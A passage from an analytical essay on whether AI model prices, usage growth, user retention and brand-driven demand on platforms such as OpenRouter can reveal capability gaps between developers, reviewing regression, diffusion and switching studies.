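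All of the measured decline took place in 2025, when the log index fell by 0.81. From January to July 2026 it rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. A flat index means that improvements no longer came at a lower price than the existing relation between price and capability would predict, so models may still have improved. Seven months are too few to show whether this will last. The result for the whole period also depends on where it starts, since leaving out the February 2025 step lowers the annual rate of decline from 0.51 to 0.43.

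The size of the decline depends even more on how one handles uncertainty about capability, because some models have few benchmark results and therefore only rough capability estimates. Zhu's planned method draws twenty plausible values for each model and combines the results, but this flattens the gradient to about 0.61 of what it would otherwise be. Treating each best estimate as exact gives an annual fall of 0.89, and a correction between the two methods gives 0.75. All three estimates drop to between 0.34 and 0.38 if the capability scale leaves out six benchmarks that Zhu's audit flagged for possible contamination.

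These figures come from the November 2026 version of the study, which corrects the first version's headline figure, a fall of 0.73 a year up to August 2026. August was the only month whose prices came from live web pages rather than archived copies, and almost all the listings changed with the source. Among 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median change was zero. Most of the apparent drop in August came from the switch in sources, so Zhu now ends the series in July.

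Zhu also withdrew a result about the price of a completed task. This price matters more to a customer than the price of a token, because models differ in how many tokens they need. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the output tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests. But Artificial Analysis had measured those token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months. Three versions of the index gave annual changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, all with intervals that include zero, so we cannot tell from these data whether the quality-adjusted price of a task rose or fell.

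### The cheapest way to reach a fixed score

In other studies, researchers pick a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and track the cost. This doesn't require estimating the gradient, or how much one more point is worth. It covers only the cheapest models that reach the chosen score, and usually only one model at a time.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes a price study by Epoch AI that used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, for about $0.30 a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

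The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, starting at 66% a quarter and slowing to 32% after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competition and better technology then remove. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking markup, not a technical advance. The decline can also be uneven. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of a fixed result on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, hardly changed for about a year and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

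Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by their price. Then they dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and regressed the log cost of the rest on score and time. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group.

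Comparing open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how much of the price decline is technical. Many companies can host an open-weight model, so its price should be close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of cheaper hardware from the open-weight price trend and attributed the remaining threefold annual fall to better algorithms. Closed models' prices fell somewhat faster, which they interpret as a sign of growing competition.

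An earlier study by Epoch AI found annual price declines from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. Gundlach and colleagues think their estimate is lower partly because they count all the tokens a model uses. Reasoning models can use so many tokens that each question is expensive even when the price per token is low.

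*Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2025 working paper by André, Bétin, Gal and Peltier for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes an index of quality-adjusted prices that covers image, sound and speech models as well as language models. Each kind of model has its own measure of quality. In the OECD's *AIKoD data*, quality for speech recognition is one minus the share of words that the model gets wrong, and quality for image generation is a rating from Artificial Analysis, rescaled to between 0 and 1. One formula adds up four component scores with different weights. The quality-adjusted price across all kinds of model fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. Zhu converts this to a fall of 0.88 a year in logs.

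| Study | What it follows | Period | Annual fall in log price | Factor by which prices fall each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | The same listings over time | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| Zhu, hedonic | All models on sale, at equal capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| OECD | Several kinds of AI model, adjusted for quality | March 2023 to January 2025 | 0.88 | 2.4 |
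| Gundlach and colleagues | The best combinations of score and cost | April 2024 to November 2025 | 1.6 to 2.3 | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman and Bye | The cheapest way to reach a fixed score | Since 2023 | 2.6 | 13 |

These rates differ mainly because they measure different things. A customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model sees prices fall at roughly the rate in the bottom row, while one who keeps the same model sees roughly the rate in the top row. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above two fixed capability levels, the median and the 75th percentile of models in January 2025, and found annual log falls of only 0.46 and 0.84. Both levels were well below the frontier at the time, and prices fall more slowly at levels that models reached long ago.

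### From price back to capability

All of these studies use capability to explain price. Running them in reverse would mean using only the prices of two models to infer which is more capable and by how much. A regression by Demirer and colleagues shows most clearly why this is difficult. They compared the price of input tokens with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for 152 models. This regression uses a scale from 0 to 100, so one point equals 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale in their other results.

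More capable models cost more on average, with each extra point on the index associated with a price about 3.9% higher. But the relation is loose. The regression accounted for only about 10% of the variation in log prices (R² = 0.101), and at almost any score, the most expensive model cost up to a hundred times as much as the cheapest.

If model A costs twice as much as model B, the reason is probably something other than capability, which accounts for only a tenth of the variation in prices. Dividing the log of 2 by the gradient (0.693 ÷ 0.039) gives about 18 points. This is the capability advantage needed to double the expected price if nothing else differed, so we can't treat it as an estimate of the gap between A and B.

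To predict capability from price, we need a regression with the two variables the other way round. We can work out its gradient from the published numbers. If r is the correlation between capability and log price, and "spread" means standard deviation, then

gradient of price on capability = r × (spread of log prices ÷ spread of capability)

gradient of capability on price = r × (spread of capability ÷ spread of log prices)

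The two gradients multiply to r² because the spreads cancel, and in a regression with one explanatory variable r² is the same as R². The gradient of capability on price is therefore 0.101 ÷ 0.039, or about 2.6 points for each unit of log price. A doubled price predicts a lead of 0.693 × 2.6, or about 1.8 points, which is a tenth of the first answer.

| A's price ÷ B's price | Points implied by dividing by the gradient | Best linear prediction from price |
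|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 59 | 6.0 |
| 15,000 | 247 | 25 |

The last row uses a real price ratio. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that input prices have ranged from $0.01 per million tokens for some small models to $150 for OpenAI's o1-pro. The first method would put these models 247 points apart on an index whose maximum is 100.

Even the better prediction is an average with a wide margin of error. Knowing a model's price reduces the typical error in a guess about its capability by only about 5% (to √(1 − 0.101), or 0.95, of its former size). Random errors in the benchmark index are no reason to prefer the larger answer. They make individual scores less accurate, but they are unrelated to price, so the average score at each price stays the same.

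More recent prices show a similarly weak link between price and performance. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) tested four models on 60 questions from LAB-Bench, a benchmark for biology research. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, at $2 per million input tokens, got 37 right. Its Haiku 5.5, at $0.10, got 36, and GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.20, got 39. Sixty questions are too few to rank models this close together, but Sonnet showed no clear advantage over Haiku on this test, despite costing twenty times as much per input token.

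On *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of current Australian clinical policy, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 79.6% at a list price of about $0.75. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from those of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which cost $5 to $10. Price had some relevance, because GPT-6 Astra, at about $10, did clearly better. But scores among models that cost less than $1 varied by at least 26 percentage points, about six times the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1.

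#### The open-weight discount

The largest error would come from comparing a closed model with an open-weight one. Demirer and colleagues added variables to their regression, including the model's age, the length of text it accepts and whether it is open-weight, and gave each developer its own baseline price. The gradient became 0.052 per point, and open-weight models were about 87% cheaper than closed models with the same score (a log price 2.00 lower), so the closed models cost 7.4 times as much.

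The regression estimates this price difference between models with equal index scores, so the capability gap on the index is zero. Anyone who mistook the price difference for a capability gap would divide 2.00 by 0.052 and conclude that the closed model was about 38 points better. That is most of the progress from GPT-4, which scored 24 on the index, to the best model at the end of 2025, which scored a little over 70.

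Adding the extra variables raises the R² for prices from 0.101 to 0.587. Much of that increase comes from variables for who made a model and how they distribute it, so the better fit does not make price a better measure of capability.

#### From price to months

A price difference can also be converted into a time lag, but the result is equally doubtful. If the price of a given capability falls thirteenfold a year, the cheapest seller would have charged 7.4 times as much about nine months earlier. At Zhu's rate of 0.51 a year, the same difference corresponds to nearly four years. Both figures measure how long prices take to fall, not when the cheaper model's developer reached a particular capability.

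The relationship between price and capability is unstable. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the gradient of log price against capability fell from 1.24 in the first 13-month period to 0.63 in the last. If one model cost twice as much as another, dividing the natural log of 2 by the gradient would give a capability gap of 0.56 standard deviations in the first period and 1.10 in the last.

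Gundlach and colleagues regressed benchmark scores on cost to estimate how much progress came from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a constant cost improved at roughly half the overall rate, so about half the progress came from higher spending. Meanwhile, the cost of running the frontier models of the day rose by a factor of three to eighteen each year.

Their cost variable is more closely tied to capability than list price is, because it includes the number of tokens, and models often answer better when they write more reasoning first. But the same model can then appear at several prices and scores, depending on how long it reasons. A capability gap inferred from the cost of a task would therefore partly reflect how much reasoning the customer had paid for.

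### Benchmarks on both sides of the equation

These price studies measure quality largely with benchmarks, which limits their ability to capture what benchmarks miss, the original reason for using market data. Even the OECD's index relies on existing tests and ratings. This problem is more basic than the loose link between price and score, and it would remain even if that link were tight.

Suppose that two models have the same benchmark score, but the more expensive one is much better at long, complicated jobs that no benchmark covers. In the regression, this advantage would be part of the residual, where nobody could distinguish it from the effect of a famous brand or a larger profit margin. If expensive models in general had such hidden strengths, the regression would still give them ordinary scores and leave the rest of their price unexplained, so it could never show that the benchmarks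 understated the gap.

The fixed-score studies have a similar weakness. If a cheap new model reaches 75% on GPQA Diamond because the questions were in its training data, the measured price of that level falls, although the ability that the score was supposed to represent hasn't become cheaper. Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

The matched-model index is the only method here that needs no benchmark, but it contains no information about quality. Unexplained price differences could serve as an independent check only if we had other evidence to compare them with. For example, one could record which models cost more than their scores predict, then see whether those models do better on tests written after their release. If they did, buyers or sellers would have known something that the old benchmarks did not show.

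### List prices, discounts and subsidies

Zhu's index uses list prices, which leave out discounts for reused text, for work that can wait, and for large contracts. If these discounts grew during the period, the prices customers paid fell faster than the index shows. Aubakirova and colleagues put the average price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OpenRouter at $1.96 per million tokens, input and output combined, while its list price was $3 per million for input alone.

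Discounts matter when inferring capability gaps from prices because they differ between sellers. In the November 2026 prices collected by *Routing Beyond Task Categories*, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and xAI's Grok 4.6 costs $2, a ratio of five. Text stored from an earlier request costs $1 per million tokens with Astra and $0.50 with Grok. An AI agent working on a long task sends much of the same text again at every step. If 90% of its input is stored text, the average input price is $1.90 for Astra and $0.65 for Grok, and the ratio drops to about three. Output tokens cost $50 per million for Astra and $6 for Grok, a ratio of more than eight.

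A list price may also be temporary or apply only to some customers. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) recorded the prices of fourteen models in August 2026, and eight of those prices came with conditions. Some were introductory rates with an expiry date, and others rose for requests above 200,000 tokens. One model in Zhu's data launched at three different prices, depending on the seller.

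Subsidies are harder to see. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies have been selling at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall in prices may come from subsidies rather than better technology. This affects price trends more than comparisons between models. If every company sold at 30% below cost, the ratios between their prices would be the same as without the subsidy. The ratios mislead when one company subsidizes more than another, for example to win customers from an established rival. A cheap model could then be as capable as an expensive one but more heavily subsidized.

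Competition has a similar effect. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that prices have declined and rivals have repeatedly challenged the technical leader. When a strong competitor arrives, the leader may have to accept a lower markup even though its model is as capable as before. But closed models' list prices often don't fall even then, because they rarely change after launch.

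What we can infer from a model's price therefore depends on the model's age. Demirer and colleagues found that an extra index point was associated with a price about 4.7% higher among recent models and about 14% higher among models more than a year old, probably because many old prices date from a time when capability was scarcer. Some of those expensive old models still had customers, even though newer models offered the same capability at a fraction of the price.

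## What does the speed of adoption show?

Some customers keep paying for old, expensive models, which shows that not everyone switches as soon as a better one is available. A new model therefore takes time to reach everyone who will eventually use it, and its usage on a given day depends on how long it has been available as well as how good it is.

### The Bass model

Diffusion studies examine how new products and ideas spread through a population. Many of them start from a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 and applied to goods such as colour televisions. Some people in the model adopt a product because of outside influence, such as advertising or news coverage, and others because they see people around them using it:

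dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted the product, and dF/dt is the speed at which that share grows. The remaining people, 1 − F, adopt at a rate of p + qF. Outside influence, p, stays constant, while imitation, qF, gets stronger as the product spreads. When imitation is the stronger force, growth starts slowly because there are few users to imitate, speeds up, and slows again when few people are left. If nobody has the product at the start, the share after t months is

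F(t) = [1 − e^(−(p+q)t)] ÷ [1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t)]

Suppose two identical AI models have the same price and the same number of eventual users, but one comes out three months later. For both, p is 0.03 and q is 0.38 a month.

| Months since the older model's launch | Older model's share of its eventual users | Newer model's share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23% | 4% | 6.5 |
| 6 | 44% | 15% | 2.9 |
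| 9 | 74% | 44% | 1.7 |
| 12 | 91% | 74% | 1.2 |

When the older model is six months old, it has about three times as many users as the newer one, even though the two are equally capable. The demand formula for market shares would convert this ratio into a quality gap of 1.07. Six months later, almost all of the difference in users is gone, although neither model has changed.

Publicity can have the same effect. If a famous developer's launch doubles p to 0.06, its model reaches 64% of its eventual users in six months instead of 44%. *Too Human to Model* (2025) explains that a higher p speeds up early adoption and makes growth peak sooner, in this example at about four months after launch instead of about six. A more capable model might also spread faster, or have more eventual users, but early sales figures aren't enough to tell these causes apart. Early sales can look the same in a small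 market that fills quickly as in a large one that fills slowly.

The basic model has no way for users to leave, so F never falls. The model fits televisions better than AI models, which people often stop using when a successor arrives.

### Weeks on OpenRouter, years in science

AI models spread much faster on OpenRouter than in this example. If adoption were always as slow as in the example, usage figures would be almost useless for comparing recent releases. Fradkin studied the launches of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025. Each model's usage jumped at launch and settled within a few weeks, apart from some slower growth afterwards. This was true even of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google did not yet have a reputation for frontier models.

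In the Bass model, a curve like this means p is large and imitation matters little, presumably because OpenRouter's customers hear about a new model almost at once. If p were 2 a month and there were no imitation, a model would reach 86% of its eventual users in one month and 98% in two. A three-month head start would then hardly matter once the newer model was two months old. Waiting a month or two after a launch before comparing usage on OpenRouter should therefore remove most of the timing error.

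That remedy does not work where people adopt models slowly. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models across more than 108,000 scientific papers that cite them. An AI classifier separated papers that used a model in their research from those that only mentioned it. For models released between 2019 and 2022, adoption peaked about 3.6 years after release. Some of that delay is the time it takes to publish research.

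Models released in 2019 took 4.0 years to peak, while those released in 2023 took 1.5 years. Each later release year is associated with a 27% shorter time to the peak, so a model released two years after another would be expected to peak in about half the time. Once Trišović accounted for release year, a model's size, design and openness explained very little of the remaining variation in timing. Size is only a rough substitute for capability, but in these data a faster rise mostly reflects a later release, so it is weak evidence that a model is better.

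### Where a new model's users come from

A model that is adopted quickly could be drawing users from its developer's previous model, from rivals, or from people who weren't using AI for that task. Economists measure this with the diversion ratio, which is the fraction of a new product's sales that comes from a given existing product. If a new model processes 100 billion tokens a day, and its predecessor's usage falls by 80 billion and a rival's by 5 billion, the diversion ratios are 80% and 5%. The remaining 15 billion tokens are new demand. When a product's price rises or the product is withdrawn, the diversion ratio is the fraction of its lost sales that goes to each alternative.

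Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its users mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not from rivals. The older model's usage fell almost one for one as the new model's rose, a diversion ratio close to 100%. Claude 4 Sonnet later displaced 3.7 in the same way, although a substantial number of customers kept using 3.7. On Azure, the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024 immediately and steeply reduced the share of firms using the two most popular existing models.

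Both studies conclude that Gemini 2.0 Flash instead enlarged the market. It was fast and cheap but not a frontier model, and it soon processed more tokens than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, though their usage did not fall. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion about xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which gained a huge share within a week.

The Claude launches are the best evidence of capability here, because so little else changed. Claude 4 Sonnet had the same developer and brand as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly the same price, so customers who switched probably thought it was better. But their choice doesn't show how much better it was, or how far Anthropic was ahead of Google or OpenAI, if at all.

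#### What a before-and-after comparison assumes

These studies compared usage before and after each launch, although ideally researchers would give a new model to some customers at random and withhold it from others. The comparison is valid only if nothing else of similar importance happened at the same time, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, and if the launch itself neither drew people to OpenRouter nor drove them away.

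Grok Code Fast 1 probably violates the second assumption. Some coding apps offered it for free, which may have drawn users to OpenRouter from other channels. OpenRouter's market would then have grown more than the whole market.

Rapid growth also makes lost customers hard to see. Fradkin reports that OpenRouter's daily traffic rose from about 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion between January and April 2025. At a steady rate, traffic would have grown about 43% every 20 days. A rival whose usage stayed flat for 20 days after a launch would therefore be 30% below the level needed to keep pace with the platform. The lack of a visible decline in rivals' usage is weak evidence that a new model took no customers from them.

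The platform's total traffic also casts some doubt on whether Gemini 2.0 Flash enlarged the market. Demirer and colleagues found that total tokens did not rise unusually after major launches, except that of Grok Code Fast 1. Gemini may have added too little traffic to stand out from the trend, or other models may have grown less than they would have without it.

When events overlap, it is hard to tell where a model's new usage came from. In one week of autumn 2026, a new version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash gained about 14.5 trillion tokens on OpenRouter while the old version lost about 3.1 trillion, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*, a trade-press report on traffic up to November 1. Dividing the loss by the gain gives a diversion ratio of 21%. But that same week MiniMax, another Chinese developer, began charging for its M3.1 Flash model, which lost about 7.5 trillion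 tokens. Some of those tokens may have gone to DeepSeek, and nobody can tell how many from the totals.

Some moves to the new DeepSeek version also required no decision. DoNews reports that the new version used the same access point as the old one, so developers could switch without changing their code. When an AI company redirects traffic this way, a rapid changeover is weak evidence of what customers think of the new model.

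Free trials can make early adoption look stronger than lasting demand. MiniMax's model processed 13.7 trillion tokens in its last free week and 6.2 trillion in the first week that customers had to pay. Three weeks later, according to Liu, the weekly total was 4.3 trillion, less than a third of the free level.

### Turnover among the leaders

Leading models on OpenRouter rarely stay in front for long. In December 2025, the ten most popular models handled about 60% of tokens. The same models had handled only about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February. During 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of any developer at some point. Liu describes a further change over the following year. In the week of November 24, 2025, a Grok model from xAI was first and eight of the top nine models came from outside China. By November 2026, DeepSeek was first and Chinese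 models held most of the top nine places.

The top model in a token ranking can change because of a price cut or a new free model, even when the capability frontier has not moved. The new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led OpenRouter's ranking for at least five weeks in autumn 2026, yet DoNews reports that it scored only 32 on the latest version of Artificial Analysis's index, far behind the leading group. Changes in the ranking would show that no company can stay ahead in capability for more than a few months only if the most used model were also the most capable.

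The most capable model has also been changing more often, but the evidence for this comes from benchmarks. On the older index that Demirer and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for about a year. From the spring of 2024, developers overtook one another more often, usually by small margins.

Other parts of the market also have high turnover. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a separate system for running models, where DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1 dominated the early months. They later lost share to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and traffic spread over a wider range of models. Qwen3-32B has about a twentieth as many parameters as R1, so lower running costs could explain some of its gains.

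The open-weight model that people most often install on their own machines can be very weak. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet-reachable computers running Ollama, a program for hosting such models. The most common model changed quickly at first, but from July 2025 it was smollm2:135m, which has only 135 million parameters. Ranking models by installations would put this tiny model ahead of far more capable ones. These exposed machines are an unusual sample, though, and an installed model may go unused.

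Turnover is more informative within a single type of work. In programming, Demirer and colleagues found that the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then 4, then 4.5, immediately after each release. In trivia and marketing, customers had not yet moved to the latest version of their favourite Google model. The simplest explanation is that programmers had more use for the improvements. But legal users also upgraded quickly while paying the lowest average price of any category, so a fast upgrade doesn't mean that customers would pay much for extra capability.

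### Users who stay

If customers keep using a model after newer ones appear, it may do something for them that earlier models could not. Aubakirova and colleagues explored this idea with OpenRouter's user records. They divided each model's users into cohorts by starting month and measured how many were active in later months. Users who stopped and came back counted as active again.

Most cohorts shrank quickly, but a few early ones lasted. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active in the fifth month, as were about 40% of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Later cohorts of both models had substantially lower retention.

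Aubakirova and colleagues call this the Cinderella "glass slipper" effect. They suppose that there are always valuable tasks that no model can yet do at an acceptable cost. Customers try each new frontier model on these tasks, and when one finally works, they build their software around it. Later models may be just as good, but these customers then have little reason to switch. A group of early customers who stay would therefore mark an advance in capability, and the absence of such a group would suggest that the model was no better than its rivals.

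The evidence fits this account only in part. The most extreme example is GPT-4o mini, whose July 2024 cohort stayed while all later ones left. Fradkin classifies it as "fast and cheap", not state of the art. It may have been the first to do certain jobs at a low enough price, but that wouldn't show that it was ahead in capability. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no lasting cohort, even though it was one of the most heavily used models on the platform.

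The early cohorts probably also contained different kinds of customers from the later ones. Claude 4 Sonnet took most of its usage from Claude 3.7, so many of its first users must already have had working products built on Anthropic's models. People who arrived months later were more likely to be trying it out. Early users could therefore stay longer even if the new model made no new tasks possible.

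Some customers may stay with a model only because they haven't looked at the alternatives. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications whose AI model the provider had withdrawn. Four in five genuine migrations took place after the old model had stopped working, and late migrations were more common when the provider had given little notice. Developers who leave a withdrawn model in their software are unlikely to be comparing the available ones every month. Companies with paying customers may be more careful than these open-source projects.

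Aubakirova and colleagues accept that inertia and the difficulty of switching help to keep early users, but they argue that these forces take effect after a model has been the first to solve a problem. Retention figures would look the same if habit and the difficulty of integration were the only reasons users stayed. They are also inconsistent about how hard switching is, since they describe strong lock-in for the early cohorts but attribute the quick success of new open-weight models to "low switching friction".

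Researchers could test the idea directly by taking tasks from customers who stayed and running them on the models available before the launch. If the older models failed and the new one succeeded, the cohort would mark an advance. Aubakirova and colleagues could not do this because they had no access to the text of requests. They also have a commercial interest in the result, since OpenRouter earns fees when customers try new models and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. They recommend lasting cohorts to investors as perhaps the best predictor of a durable advantage. Their commercial interest is a reason to want independent evidence for the interpretation, though it doesn't make the retention figures wrong.

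### The spread of AI as a whole

News reports often use "AI adoption" in a much broader sense, to mean the spread of AI across firms, workers and countries. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and Gallup polls employees on how often they use it at work. Microsoft estimates the share of each country's working-age population that uses AI tools. Anthropic compares the use of its Claude models with population, by country and by US state.

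The first three of these measures combine the models of many developers, so they can't show the distance between the leader and its followers. If the share of firms using AI rose from 20% to 25% in a year, for example, the figure would be the same whether every firm kept its old model or moved to a far better one. Anthropic's data cover only one developer, but low Claude use in a country may only mean that people there prefer, or can only get, something else.

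Adoption also differs for many reasons other than model quality. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), on generative AI in European workplaces, notes that adoption varies widely even between occupations whose tasks seem equally suited to AI. The characteristics of workers and their workplaces affect whether potential uses become actual ones. Employees at two banks could use the same model at very different rates because one bank offers training and the other restricts what staff may type into it.

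Adoption can stall while models improve. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) looked for signs of AI in texts by consumers, companies and international organisations, and found that its use had levelled off instead of growing steadily as standard models of technology diffusion predict. The people most likely to use AI for such writing may already have been using it, or cost, rules and worries about authenticity may have held back the rest. Better models may also write text that is harder to detect, which would make adoption look slower than it was.

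Surveys of this kind would be more useful for inferring capability gaps if they recorded which model each firm used, for what work, and which models it had used before. A sudden rise in adoption among firms that had tried earlier models and given up would be good evidence that the new model could do something its predecessors could not. Showing a gap between developers would also require evidence that those firms had tried the rival models available at the time and rejected them for failing at the work.

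## How much of demand comes from brand, habit and distribution?

Customers can pass over a rival model that would do their work well. They may trust a familiar name, have software that already depends on another model, or get a different model through a contract they signed for something else. Nagle and Yue tried to measure how much these reasons matter by looking for customers who pay more for a model that scores lower.

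### Paying more for a lower score

The study combined each model's daily tokens and prices on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 with benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis and ratings from LMArena, where people vote between answers from anonymous models. Closed models accounted for 80% of tokens and 96% of spending. In the week of September 14, customers spent $2.70 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on those of DeepSeek, the highest-earning developer of open models.

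The size of the price gap depends on the averaging method. Nagle and Yue report a sixfold difference because, weighted by usage, open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones. Their average prices for the summer, $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, give a ratio of about eight. The performance gap also varies by test. Open models reached 89.6% of closed models' scores on GPQA and 93.0% on MMLU Pro, a test of general knowledge, but only 83.3% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench figure is probably the most relevant because so much of OpenRouter's traffic is programming.

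Nagle and Yue then used regressions on July 2025 data to compare open and closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. The open models had 63% to 88% less usage. Each version of the regression covered between 82 and 264 models. The difference in usage was not statistically significant in the versions that let the effect of benchmark scores differ between open and closed models.

A closed model is "dominated" if some open model scores higher and costs less. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on GPQA against 0.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 0.52 on LiveCodeBench against 0.46. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, yet GPT-4.1 had orders of magnitude more usage.

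To put a value on such choices, Nagle and Yue simulated moving all of each dominated closed model's tokens to an open model that beat it, for every week from June to August 2025. When several open models qualified, they tried choosing the best, the cheapest, and the one with the best ratio of performance to price. They repeated the simulation with four benchmarks. Simulated spending on OpenRouter fell by between 57.4% and 80.0%, with a median of 70.6%, and the average benchmark score rose by about 14%.

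Finally, Nagle and Yue scale this up to the whole market. They start from a market size of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025, which the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies. Assuming exponential growth, they estimate $35.1 billion for the full year. Applying the 70.6% savings rate gives $24.8 billion in forgone savings, and other market sizes and savings rates give between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

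These figures probably overstate what customers could have saved. The simulation compares models on one benchmark at a time, so it can replace a closed model that scores worse on science questions but is better at the programming its customers do. It also leaves out the cost of switching, as Eastwood notes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, an article for the MIT Sloan business school.

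Another problem is that Nagle and Yue use the price of each open model's cheapest host, which may offer a worse service. OpenRouter's page for the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash (*Z.ai*, 2026) lists 36 hosts. The cheapest charged $0.03 per million input tokens and was up for only 80% of the previous three days. The model's developer, Z.ai, charged $0.15 and was up almost all the time. Scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from about 82% to 92.5% across the few hosts with published results, although all ran the same model. Nagle and Yue report that using the median host's price doesn't change their conclusions, but a model's benchmark score may still not match what a customer gets.

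Part of the estimated saving also doesn't depend on open models. Nagle and Yue ran the simulation in reverse, moving every open model's customers to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending rose by only 1.0% to 3.5%, partly because many open models had a cheaper closed alternative. Some customers of old or expensive closed models could therefore have saved money by moving to a newer closed one.

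### Two explanations

Nagle and Yue list ten possible reasons why users choose closed models over open ones, and say they cannot separate their effects. Some are about brand, trust and convenience. Managers may feel safer with an established vendor, want a company they can hold legally responsible, or wrongly believe that an open model would expose their data. Another possible reason is that closed models really are better in ways the benchmarks don't measure, such as how often a model invents facts. Only this explanation would mean that the capability gap is larger than the benchmarks suggest.

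On OpenRouter, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. Because demand responds so weakly to price, Aubakirova and colleagues lean towards quality as the explanation for demand. But the response would be weak whether customers were paying for hidden quality or never comparing prices.

Some of the hidden quality may also be unrelated to capability. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined how customers choose between hosts of open-weight models. In its sample, 77.1% of the default settings prioritized performance, such as speed, over cost.

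The two explanations make different predictions:

| Test | If customers pay for brand and convenience | If customers see hidden capability |
|---|---|---|
| Customers compare answers to their own tasks without names | The preference for the expensive model disappears | The preference remains |
| A developer sells a model at its normal price under a false name | It sells much less | It sells about as well, once people have tried it |
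| Someone else pays the cost of switching | Many customers leave | Most customers stay |
| Researchers write new tests of long, realistic jobs | The expensive model does no better than its old scores predict | It does better than its old scores predict |

### Votes without names

LMArena comes closest to the first test. A user types a request, two randomly chosen models answer, and the user votes before learning the models' names. Open models' ratings averaged 97.25% of closed models' in Nagle and Yue's data, but that percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. LMArena's ratings work like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If the closed model were rated 1,400, an open model at 97.25% of that would be about 39 points behind and would win 44% to 45% of their matchups.

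So voters who couldn't see the names had only a slight preference for closed models. That supports the brand explanation, but a small average advantage could also decide the choice if prices were equal, because a company that sends a model thousands of requests has to pick one for the whole job. It is harder to see why a company would pay six times the price for so small an advantage, unless the advantage is larger on its own work than in LMArena's chats.

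*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses these votes to estimate what people value in an answer. It applies the kind of demand model that Berry and colleagues developed for cars, treating each answer as a product. The utility of an answer depends on the model's benchmark scores and other technical features, and on the answer's tone, readability and formatting. Tastes can vary with the request, so the same user may want a short reply to a coding question and a detailed plan for a holiday. Caoui then averages each model's utility over a mix of requests like those people send to ChatGPT.

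Voters generally preferred models with high benchmark scores. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the average user's benefit from the available models rose by 38% if people chose the best model for each request, or by 54% if they stayed with one company. Caoui measures capability with benchmarks, reasoning ability and the length of text a model can take in. Better capability accounted for 61% of the gain for the average user and 71% for coding. For practical advice, style accounted for nearly half of the gain.

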